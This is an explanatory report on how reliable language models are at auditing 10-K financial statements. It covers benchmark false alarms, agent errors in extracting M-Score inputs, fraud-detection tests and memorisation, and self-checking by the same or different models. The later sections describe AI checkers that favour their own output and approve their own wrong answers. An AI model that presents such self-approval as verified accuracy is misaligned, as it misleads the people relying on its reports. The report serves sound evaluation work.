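| 0% | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 3% | 16 | 29 | 35% |
| 8.2% | 16 | 80 | 16% |

Panda's result is compatible with every row of the table, so Claude's flags might nearly all be right, or about five in six might be wrong. To show with the same confidence that at least half would be right, Claude would have to check about 235 correct statements without a false alarm. Recall is also uncertain because it comes from only 62 errors, but this matters much less. If recall were 67% instead of 79%, the lowest precision in the table would fall only from 16% to 14%.

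Seven models flagged every statement, so their 59% precision was just the share of statements that were wrong. Among the 1,000 filings, where only 2% are wrong, their precision would fall to 2%, and a reviewer who followed up every flag would have to read all 1,000.

These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way on full filings as on Panda's short versions. The 2% is only an illustration, and the prevalence of some problems, such as earnings manipulation, is hard to estimate.

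### Whether the models or the prompt are at fault

Much of the blame lies with the prompt. Panda asked the models whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, without mentioning that the statements leave lines out. For Cisco, the literal answer is no. The rule-based program can't have had this check among its 15 rules, because it would have raised a false alarm on Cisco. So Panda gave the models at least one misleading rule that the program did not have to apply. The models also had to choose between "error" and "no error", and could not answer that the information was insufficient.

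However, the models are also partly at fault. An accountant would know that a company like Cisco has current assets other than cash, receivables and inventory, and the prompt told the models to flag only genuine errors. Claude Sonnet 4 coped with the same checklist. Even GPT-4.1 sometimes allowed for missing detail. For example, it passed Berkshire Hathaway's statements as "internally consistent within the level of detail given".

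In a second prompt, Panda tells the model not to assume that a total includes only the visible items, and not to flag a difference that missing items could explain. Comparing the models on this prompt would help settle the matter, but Panda has not done so. The only results from other prompts are for MiniMax M2.5, which flagged every correct statement even without the checklist.

That evidence is weak, partly because Panda used a program to guess many of the verdicts from keywords. MiniMax often failed to use the required format, and in the main test the program guessed the verdict for 73 of its 108 responses and 64 of DeepSeek R1's. Such a program could count a long discussion of possible errors as a flag, whatever the model concluded. Panda, the sole author, also ran each model only once on each set of statements.

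Other tests suggest that excessive flagging isn't limited to Panda's prompt. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in documents such as research reports, prospectuses and contracts, but not in balance sheets or income statements. GPT-4o found 52–79% of the errors across three groups, but only 28–43% of its flags were right. Human reviewers found fewer errors, 44–61%, but 83–85% of their flags were right. In one case, GPT-4o objected to the year 2025 in a sentence about a company's report for the first quarter of 2025. A much larger share of Qwen3-14B's flags were right when it reasoned before answering, so the problem may depend partly on how a model is run.

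Models can do better when given complete documents. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, including 75 quarterly reports. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and typically listed about three suspected problems per document. The researchers also ran it on 50 unaltered papers about language technology and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions (69%) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed.

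A precision of 69% is much better than random flagging, but half of those papers were chosen because they contained a known mistake, and a research paper may have more errors than an audited 10-K. The result also suggests that documents assumed to be clean may contain errors. If nobody has checked the originals thoroughly, some apparent false alarms will be correct.

The number of rules may matter too. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave models fuller tables from 2024 10-Ks, along with accounting rules that a program could verify. The models did well when checking one rule, but much worse when working out which of several rules a table broke. Panda's prompt raised 15 questions at once, some of them misleading.

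Showing the models every line may not eliminate the false alarms, since a similar repair had disappointing results elsewhere. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, audited a test made from excerpts of venture-financing documents and found that for 17 of its 470 questions the excerpt lacked the evidence needed for an answer. When asked each question 20 times, models gave inconsistent answers in 34% of cases for these 17 questions, compared with 9% for the questions that passed the audit. Alam then supplied excerpts containing the evidence for ten of the 17, but the answers became only slightly more consistent, by an amount that could be due to chance. He still calls such questions "defective by construction", and the same could fairly be said of a test that asks whether three of Cisco's six lines add up to the total.

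The missing lines and the misleading checklist probably caused most of the false alarms in FinVerBench, but only a rerun with complete statements and the second prompt could show how many. Tools might also help, though Panda instructed the GPT-5 models not to use any. Panda rightly argues that a calculator would make no difference because the sums were already correct, but an agent that could open Cisco's 10-K would quickly find the missing $16.8 billion.

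### An earlier study without false alarms

A year earlier, a different group from the one behind FinAuditing had reached nearly the opposite result. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both much weaker than the models in FinVerBench. Both models flagged every table that contained an error and no correct ones. *AuditBench* (2025) has the same abstract and is apparently the same study, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

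Wang and colleagues transcribed 371 tables from the financial statements of S&P 500 companies. Because companies keep their transaction records private, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate fictional transactions that added up to each figure. For example, it split Apple's cash of $29,965 million into $18,000 million from iPhone sales plus $15,000 million from selling investments, less $3,035 million in payments. GPT-4 then inserted four types of error: a missing row, a wrong number, an extra row, or a row in the wrong category. The tested models received both the table and the transactions.

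This makes false alarms much easier to avoid. A model can compare each row with the transactions behind it, and if every row matches, it has no unexplained difference to interpret. In FinVerBench, a model has to decide whether a difference comes from an error or from a missing line. The prompt's wording can't explain the better result, because the prompt printed in the 2025 study describes the input as an incorrect statement. Models with the full supporting data apparently still judged correct tables correctly, which is some evidence that missing lines contribute more to false alarms than a prompt that leads a model to expect errors.

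The perfect scores call for some caution because Wang and colleagues don't report how many correct tables they tested. If it was 150, the size of each sample of wrong tables, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.5%. They conclude that language models are safe to use as a first step because the models don't create extra work, but this can hold only when the model has a complete and tidy list of transactions. Real companies have far too many transactions to fit into a prompt, and an agent that reads only a 10-K has no such list.

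The models did less well when they had to explain what was wrong. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4 named the type of error correctly about 50% of the time, but their results tables give 90% for tables with one error and 75% for tables with several. The figure closest to 50% is GPT-3.5's 48% on tables with several errors. The prompt listed the four possible types, so the models could choose from a list. GPT-4 identified the faulty row in 74% of tables with one error and 59% of those with several. It completed every stage, including citing the right accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4% and 3% of cases, respectively.

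## Screening for earnings manipulation with the Beneish M-Score

Manipulated accounts can pass consistency checks like those in FinVerBench, so analysts also look for suspicious patterns. The best-known tool is the M-Score, a formula from *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999). It combines figures from two years of a company's accounts into one score, and a score above a cutoff flags possible manipulation. Agents can now collect the inputs from thousands of 10-Ks, and some of the most confident claims about AI in forensic accounting are about this use.

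### How the score works

Beneish compared 74 companies that had manipulated their earnings with 2,332 others from the same industries, using accounts from 1982 to 1992. Seven of the M-Score's eight ratios compare one year with another, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth, TATA, measures accruals (roughly, profit not received as cash) as a share of total assets.

| Ratio | What it measures | Coefficient |
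|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Receivables as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 |
| GMI | Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 |
| AQI | Share of assets other than current assets and equipment, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 |
| SGI | Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 |
| DEPI | Rate of depreciation, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 |
| SGAI | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 |
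| TATA | (Income − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | 4.679 |
| LVGI | Debt as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 |

The score is the sum of each ratio times its coefficient, minus 4.84. Some ratios measure traces of manipulation, such as receivables that grow faster than sales, and others measure conditions that tempt managers to manipulate, such as falling margins.

The usual cutoff of −1.78 suits a user for whom missing a manipulator costs 20 to 30 times as much as a false alarm, so it allows many false alarms. According to an article from the CFA Institute (2013), a score of −1.78 corresponds to an estimated manipulation probability of about 3.75%. By that estimate, a company that scores just above the cutoff is very probably not manipulating its earnings.

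Depending on the cutoff, the M-Score caught 58–76% of the manipulators whose accounts Beneish used to fit it, and wrongly flagged 7.6–17.5% of the other companies. On companies he held back for testing, it caught only about half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten of the others.

The M-Score can miss a manipulator such as Northfold. In the earlier example, 30 of its 500 in revenue came from customers who don't exist. If we assume that its 2024 revenue was 450 and set the ratios that depend on other missing 2024 figures to 1, its score is about −2.5, well below the cutoff. Its receivables grew only slightly faster than its sales, and its cash from operations exceeded its profit, so the ratios showed little sign of the fraud.

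### From one misread figure to a flag

Suppose a larger company has income of 80, cash from operations of 100 and total assets of 1,000. Its TATA is (80 − 100) / 1,000, or −0.02, which contributes −0.09 to the score. If the other seven ratios are all 1, their weighted values and the constant add up to −2.48, so the score is about −2.57 and the company isn't flagged.

Now suppose the agent takes the cash flow from the wrong line, where the company reports (100) for spending on investments, and records cash from operations as −100. TATA becomes (80 + 100) / 1,000, or 0.18, which contributes 0.84 to the score. This one error raises the score to about −1.64, enough to flag the company for manipulation, and raises the estimated probability of manipulation from 0.5% to 5%.

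Few errors in the other inputs would push the same company past the cutoff. To do so on its own, DSRI would have to reach 1.86, SGI 1.89, GMI 2.50, AQI 2.96 or DEPI 7.90. An error in SGAI or LVGI couldn't do it, because even a ratio of zero would raise the score too little. Some errors also partly cancel. If an agent took last year's sales from a nine-month column, SGI would rise by a third, but DSRI would fall by a quarter. A reviewer with little time should therefore check income and cash from operations first.

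The same misreading can hide a manipulator. If cash from operations was −100 but the agent recorded 100, the score would fall from −1.64 to −2.57, and the company would no longer be flagged.

### Three claims that reports run together

"The agent correctly flagged the company" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent extracted the inputs correctly | A person finds each figure in the filing and compares |
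| The agent calculated the score correctly | An ordinary program applies the published definitions to the same inputs |
| The company manipulated its earnings | Evidence beyond the score, such as an enforcement case, an admission or internal records |

Even the calculation takes some care to check, because several versions of the formula are in use. Beneish originally calculated accruals from changes in the balance sheet, while many later users subtract operating cash flow from income. The two methods give the same result for Northfold but can differ for a company that has made acquisitions. Northfold's only assets are cash, receivables and equipment, so its AQI is zero divided by zero, and the program needs a rule for that case.

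A mistake in a definition can also spread to everyone who copies it. In an article for the financial-data company LSEG, Zornoza inverts DEPI, defining it as this year's depreciation rate divided by last year's. If a company's rate fell from 10% to 8%, the correct ratio would be 1.25, but the printed formula gives 0.8. DEPI has a small coefficient, so the score would change by only 0.05, but that could still move a company across the cutoff.

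A correctly calculated score can also flag an honest company. If the invented company bought a competitor of its own size, its sales would double. The resulting SGI of 2 would raise its score from −2.57 to −1.68, past the cutoff, even if no other ratio changed. Beneish warned that users have to find out whether a distortion comes from manipulation or from a structural cause.

Zornoza cites a study that did not follow this advice and concluded from M-Scores that 67% of the companies it reviewed had manipulated at least half of their financial statements. M-Scores can't establish this, because the formula wrongly flags up to 17.5% of honest companies.

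An M-Score flag can be useful to an investor even if the company did not manipulate its earnings. In *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013), companies with high M-Scores had lower stock returns, because the score helped forecast changes in accruals. Profits that far exceed cash flow often fall later, whether or not anyone manipulated them.

### What practitioners claim

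One of the more careful claims for agents comes from a blog post, *LLM agents in quantitative finance, where they actually pay off* (Deva, 2026). Deva ran agents on the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, for a research product called Leviathan. The agent fetches a 10-K, extracts the three financial statements, calculates the M-Score's eight ratios and records where each figure came from. In an internal benchmark of 1,847 filings, it matched a human analyst on the score's inputs "in 94 percent of cases".

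Deva does not define a "case". The definition matters a great deal because the calculation needs about 22 figures: ten items for each of two years, plus income and cash from operations. The table shows what 94% would mean under three definitions, assuming errors are independent.

| If a "case" is | Filings with every input right |
|---|---|
| A whole filing | 94% |
| One of the eight ratios | 61% |
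| One of the 22 figures | 26% |

Errors tend to cluster in the same filings, so the two lower figures are probably too pessimistic, but the range is still wide.

The post also doesn't state who the analyst was or whether they extracted the figures before seeing the agent's answers. Deva estimates that a junior analyst needs about 20 minutes to extract a few of these ratios from a straightforward filing. At that rate, 1,847 filings would take more than 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Someone may have done this, but checking the agent's answers would have been much quicker, and people who see a plausible number first are more likely to accept it.

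According to Deva, the remaining 6% were failures almost entirely in non-standard filings, including restated ones, and companies that restate their accounts are more likely than others to have manipulated them. The agent also tends to "quietly pick the wrong number" for accruals when a company doesn't report them on a separate line. Accruals determine TATA, the ratio with by far the largest coefficient. An agent could therefore match the analyst on most inputs and still be unreliable on the companies and figures that matter most.

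Deva does not define a correct flag or compare any flags with known manipulation. The 94% is evidence only about extraction. PulseAugur's *LLM agents excel at forensic accounting in quantitative finance*, an AI-written summary of the post, nevertheless restates the 94% as a claim that agents can compute scores such as the M-Score "with high accuracy".

*Harnessing AI for Smarter Forensic Audits*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, recommends checking an AI's M-Score with a Python program and claims that this "eliminates AI hallucination risks". A program can catch bad arithmetic, but if it receives the misread cash flow of −100, it will calculate the same M-Score of −1.64 and appear to confirm the false warning of manipulation.

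Agents did less well in an academic test, *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), which had them work from the XBRL data of large US companies. One task asked for the M-Score flag, some of its ratios, and parts of the Piotroski F-Score, a published screen for financial strength. Eight models averaged 0.436 out of 1 without help and 0.535 when they could use written procedures and tested programs. A flag was correct if it matched the one the researchers calculated, so even a perfect score would not show that any company had manipulated its earnings.

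In a separate task, extracting standard items from XBRL data, the average was 0.68 with or without help. This is well below Deva's 94%, although tagged data should be easier to use than a whole 10-K. But the average includes two models with severe technical failures, so a good agent probably does better.

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tested the effects of giving agents the written procedures and the programs separately. Across all 12 tasks, the procedures alone raised scores by 5.6 points and the programs alone by 19.5. Many of these tasks involved heavier mathematics than the M-Score, but the result supports leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. The agent's errors would then mostly come from extracting the wrong figures from the filing.

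### Checking only the flagged companies

Investigating a company takes time, so analysts usually investigate only flagged companies. This is called partial verification, and it lets them estimate precision but not recall.

Suppose the M-Score flags 80 of 1,000 companies, and investigators establish that eight of those 80 manipulated their earnings. Precision is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Recall depends on how many manipulators are among the 920 companies that nobody investigated.

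| Manipulators among the 920 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 7.3% |
| 72 | 10% | 7.8% |

The false positive rate hardly changes from row to row, because most of the 920 companies are honest in every row. But the results of the investigation could come from a screen that catches most manipulators or from one that misses nearly all of them. Investigating more flagged companies would not show which is true, so the analysts would also have to examine some of the unflagged ones.

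Partial verification also misses extraction errors that prevent a flag. If the agent records cash from operations as −100 instead of 100 and this triggers a false flag, a reviewer who opens every flagged filing will notice the error and remove the flag. The opposite mistake would leave the filing unflagged, so nobody would open it. Deva recommends sending figures to a person when the agent has low confidence in them. That is sensible, but nobody would review a wrong figure in which the agent has high confidence.

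### How common manipulation is

Published counts of manipulation include only discovered cases. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese test, collected 41,691 annual reports from about ten years, along with 6,712 amended ones, and identified 668 amendments related to fraud. That is equal to about 1.6% of the number of annual reports, but the rate is rough, partly because one fraud can lead a company to amend several years of reports.

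This count was itself only partly verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasons for the amendments and decided which ones indicated fraud. The researchers then reviewed every amendment it labelled as fraud and found that fewer than 5% seemed unrelated to fraud. They don't report reviewing the other 6,044, so the count leaves out any frauds Claude missed there.

At a prevalence of 1.6%, a screen with the M-Score's highest published rates (76% recall and 17.5% false positives) would have a precision of about 7%. Precision would rise to 19% if the true prevalence were 5% and to 33% if it were 10%, but most flags would still be wrong, even with perfect extraction.

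The false positive rate also depends on which companies are screened. When Zornoza applied the M-Score to the S&P 500, an average of about 14 companies a year scored above the cutoff, roughly 3% of the index, although some companies dropped out because of missing data. The average score was −2.64. Small, fast-growing companies have more volatile ratios, so a screen of the Russell 3000 would probably flag a larger share.

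### Enforcement cases and restatements as an answer key

Researchers usually treat a company as a manipulator if the SEC took action against it. Dechow et al. (2011) explain that such companies almost certainly did manipulate their accounts, but that the SEC never acts against many other manipulators. It has a limited budget and picks companies for which it has strong evidence. Many of these have already restated their earnings, attracted press attention or been reported to the SEC by a whistleblower.

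Undiscovered manipulation distorts both error rates. When a screen correctly flags a manipulator that regulators haven't found, the flag counts as a false positive. Measured recall can also be too high, because the frauds regulators find are presumably more conspicuous than those they miss.

Restatements cover more companies, but *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) points out that most correct mistakes, not fraud. Many companies restated their accounts in 2021 around the time of an SEC staff statement on accounting for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. Most of these companies had gone public through special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money to buy a business. A screen could do well on such restatements by recognising SPACs, even if it couldn't detect manipulation.

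Slow detection is also a problem. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) reports detection delays of up to 16 years and treats a case as clean only after at least eight years without a fraud label. By that standard, a 10-K for 2025 could not serve as a clean example until the 2030s.

### Language models that look for fraud directly

A language model can also read a report and judge it without a formula. Sugiura and colleagues tested this by giving models 224 Japanese annual reports, 122 of them linked to fraud. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent report a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

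Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the language models, with 0.73, and GPT-5 scored 0.67. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, scored 0.75 using only a summary of key figures. It was trained on 865 labelled reports, while the language models were given no examples. The prompt may also have lowered the language models' scores by discouraging the kind of ratio analysis behind the M-Score. It stated that the numbers were consistent and instructed the models to focus on non-numerical inconsistencies and logical red flags.

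Some of the signal may have come from the type of company, because the clean reports were a random sample and were not matched to the fraudulent ones by size or industry. In a simpler statistical model, large companies appeared more likely to count as clean. Some language models also cited the reputation of a company's auditor as evidence that its accounts were honest.

A model might also flag a company because it remembers the scandal. To test this, Sugiura and colleagues asked seven models to name the company from its financial tables, and none got more than 5% right. Accuracy was no higher for older reports, which the models were more likely to have seen in training. But the best score came from a version that included the report's text as well as its tables, so the name test doesn't rule out recognition in that version. With tables alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 0.63.

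Models can recognize companies much more often from text. Efe and colleagues studied transcripts of earnings calls rather than filings. On these calls, executives discuss results with analysts. They matched 109 calls that came before a restatement with 218 similar calls from other companies, and removed the names of companies and people. A model with 27 billion parameters still gave the exact stock ticker for 66% of the transcripts.

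| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full transcript with names removed, language model | 0.665 |
| Company name and date only, same language model | 0.651 |
| Public data such as size, losses and late filings, simple statistical model | 0.651 |
| Words in the transcript, simple statistical model | 0.628 |

The language model did nearly as well when given only the name and date as when given the whole call. It was also released in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have included them. Combining the model with the public data raised the AUC by 0.069, but the researchers rightly do not credit that gain to the transcript alone.

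Language models can also identify a company from its financial figures. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of economic data from before their training cutoff. The financial statements from a famous American fraud are probably easier to recognise than those of a small Japanese company, so Sugiura and colleagues' 5% may not apply to 10-Ks.

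Hiding a company's identity more thoroughly can also remove information a model needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes methods that paraphrase the whole text as well as removing names. In one of its examples, a company plans to lay off 10,000 employees. This could be a crisis or a minor adjustment, depending on the company's size, and a model may be unable to tell which once the identifying details are gone.

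Other studies have weaker controls. *Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) uses reports from 1995 to 2024 and states that its system outperformed other methods on average. Its abstract mentions no check for whether the language model already knew the companies, although its training data likely covers most of those years.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from SEC enforcement cases against 84 companies, but its two tasks on detecting misleading text contain no honest examples. In one, models were given the original figures, the restated figures and management's explanation of the results, and had to classify the explanation as correct or misleading. GPT-5.5 answered "misleading" in all 34 cases and scored 100%. In the other, models were given only a passage from the original report. GPT-5.5 labeled 4.1% of the 294 passages misleading,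 and the best model, a version of Qwen, labeled 24.5% misleading.

A program that always answered "misleading" would score 100% on both tasks. GPT-5.5's two scores probably differ because it received different evidence in each task. Restated figures show that something was wrong, but a passage that misleads by leaving something out may look normal. The low score also suggests that GPT-5.5 made little use of anything it remembered about these companies.

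Sugiura and colleagues suggest using reports published after a model's training cutoff, so that the outcomes can't be in its training data. However, nobody knows yet which of those reports are fraudulent. Researchers could save the model's flags now and score them as frauds come to light, but after eight years the model would be long obsolete.

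## When a system checks its own work

Evidence of fraud can take years to emerge, and people reread filings slowly, so developers often have a language model check an agent's output. This is called self-validation when the checker is the same system or another copy of the same model. Self-validation usually produces an approval rate, such as 98% of figures approved, which is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate.

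### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 figures and gets 50 of them wrong. One checker misses 10% of those errors, leaving 5. Another misreads filings in the same ways as the extractor, so it misses 60% of the errors, leaving 30. If neither rejects any correct figures, the first approves 955 figures and the second approves 980, so the worse checker has the higher approval rate.

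Real checkers also reject some correct figures, which can make the two look identical.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct figures rejected | Figures approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of errors | 45 | 5 | 19 | 936 |
| Misses 60% of errors | 20 | 30 | 44 | 936 |

The relation between these quantities is:

approval rate = error rate × miss rate + (1 − error rate) × (1 − false rejection rate)

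The system's owner sees only the approval rate. The three rates on the right are all unknown, and many combinations of them give 93.6%.

The same thing happens with real filings. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) tested models on 600 questions they wrote about the 10-Ks of 28 companies. Each question asks for a total, such as operating expenses, that the researchers had removed from the table, leaving its components. A language model then judged each answer. *VeriFin* does not name the judge, but each model apparently judged its own answers. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions and judging prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5, which did judge its own answers. The counts for the other four models are calculated from the published rates.

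| Model | Correct answers, of 600 | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 580 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 117 | 207 | 167 |
| Qwen3-30B | 368 | 253 | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 501 | 258 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 597 | 555 | 1 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally accurate, but the judge approved 580 of Llama's answers and only 207 of Qwen2.5's. Qwen3-30B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same number of answers approved, but 87 of Qwen3's approved answers were wrong, compared with only 4 of Claude's. Claude's approval rate was low because it rejected 247 of its own 501 correct answers.

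A miss rate of 60% is also plausible. Guan and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 357 longer financial analyses by five models, and it approved 120 of the 190 wrong ones, or 63%. It had missed only 4% of the wrong answers when checking its own short sums. A checker's miss rate on one task is therefore weak evidence about its miss rate on another.

### What a checker shares with the extractor

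The more a checker has in common with the extractor, the more likely it is to repeat the extractor's mistakes. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds.

| Check | What it shares with the extractor | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Weights, instructions, filing text and the reasoning behind the answer | A second look |
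| Fresh copy of the same model | Weights, and usually instructions and filing text | Distance from the earlier reasoning |
| Different model | Probably much of the training data, and usually the filing text | Different weights |
| Fixed rule or outside source | Sometimes the extracted figures | Logic or data from outside the model |

The filing text is an often overlooked source of error. If the software that converts a 10-K to plain text drops a column heading, any model that reads the text may take Northfold's 2024 receivables for the 2025 figure. Checking the original document would catch this mistake, but adding a second model from another company wouldn't help if it read the same text. A fixed rule that tests only the extracted figures can also fail, as with the balance sheet copied from Northfold's 2024 column.

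### Review by the same model

In the simplest self-check, a model reviews the answer it has just given. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, criticise the answer and then try again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier researchers had reported gains, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one.

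A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), argued that self-correction works with a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word. Those conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had tested two models under them. Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200.

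These models are long obsolete, and many newer ones check their work without being asked. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. An additional self-check barely helped these newer models, probably because they had already done one.

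A model can also overlook an error because the error is in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave their own mistakes uncorrected but fix the same mistakes when they come from a user or another outside source. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" to the output cut it by 89.3%.

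So the models had the ability to find these errors but did not use it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning. But an inserted error usually conflicts with what the model would have written, so the model can notice it on a second look. A model that has itself mistaken a nine-month column for a three-month one may well make the same mistake when it checks.

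A system may gain little from reviewing its work in a fresh conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Reviews in a fresh conversation had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original conversation, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

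One possible reason is self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) as a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by people or other models. They point out that a model can do this without recognising the text as its own. The preference is often justified, because a capable model's answers may be better. But *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found harmful self-preference, mainly on questions that the evaluator itself gets wrong, which are the cases a self-check is supposed to catch.

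The most direct measurement comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), fresh copies of six models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers the same model had given. Jin and colleagues then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for each model's overall leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70–90% of its own.

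Hiding the answer did not solve the problem. When the models solved the question again from scratch, they made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of the cases they had got wrong. The models were small and the task was reading images, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model reading a 10-K. But the design suits the question, and a similar experiment on filings would be valuable.

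Self-checkers can also be too strict, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was with its own sums. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and reviewed its own solutions. The model rejected 85% of its wrong answers but also 35% of its right ones. Its score rose from 52 to 58 after revision, which could be chance. Most of the false rejections did no harm, but only because the model kept its original answers when it revised. In the three cases where it changed a right answer, the new answer was wrong.

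Models therefore do not always approve their own errors. The direction of the bias varies with the model, the task and the prompt, which makes a self-check even harder to interpret when its bias has not been measured.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A second model is less useful as a checker if it tends to make the same errors as the extractor. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points, so using a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee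 that its errors will be independent.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer appear to share an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Multiple-choice questions may also raise agreement because they offer only a few tempting wrong answers, while a number can be wrong in many ways. But filings contain tempting wrong numbers too, such as the one in the neighbouring column, the adjusted profit or the figure for a single segment.

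A second model can get many of the same figures wrong as the extractor, even if it is accurate overall, because some tables are confusing for any reader. Suppose it also has a 5% error rate and extracts the same 1,000 figures. If its errors were independent, it would be wrong on only two or three of the 50 figures the extractor got wrong. If it got 25 of those 50 figures wrong, and gave the same wrong number as the extractor 60% of the time, the two models would agree on 15 wrong figures, and anyone who treated agreement as proof would accept them.

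Adding models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A vote in FinVerBench would have done even worse, because seven models wrongly flagged every correct statement.

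A different model is still usually a better checker than a copy of the extractor. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example with 1,000 figures, where the extractor is 95% accurate and the checkers reject nothing correct, the gain is 4.5 points for the better checker and 1.9 for the worse one. In the study, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the extractor's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

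Later experiments had similar results. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than a fresh copy of the original model. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

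Tanveer's outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, found 56% of the errors, compared with 85% for the self-review, but rejected only one of the 52 right answers. The final score rose from 52 to 64. A smaller number of mostly justified rejections is more useful to someone with limited time to review them.

### Rules and filed data

Guan and colleagues give an example of an error that a model can explain but a rule can catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that Texas Instruments' current assets in fiscal 2025 were $8,946 million. In a new call, the same model then had to reconstruct the calculation behind that answer.

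| Current assets ($ million) | Model's reconstruction | Company's tagged calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3,225 | 3,225 |
| Short-term investments | 1,656 | 1,656 |
| Receivables | 1,963 | 1,963 |
| Inventory | – | 4,804 |
| Prepaid expenses | 2,102 | 2,102 |
| Total | 8,946 | 13,750 |

The model's four figures all appear in the filing and it added them correctly, so a check of quotes and arithmetic finds nothing wrong. A program rejected the answer because the company's own XBRL calculation includes inventory, which the model left out.

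Hall and colleagues' checker, also called VeriFin, works in much the same way. A language model identifies which total the question is about, and a program recalculates it from the filed facts. On the 600 questions, the checker approved no wrong answers from any of six models, but it rejected 37 to 73 correct answers from each. Guan and colleagues' system approved one wrong answer from Claude and rejected 17 correct ones.

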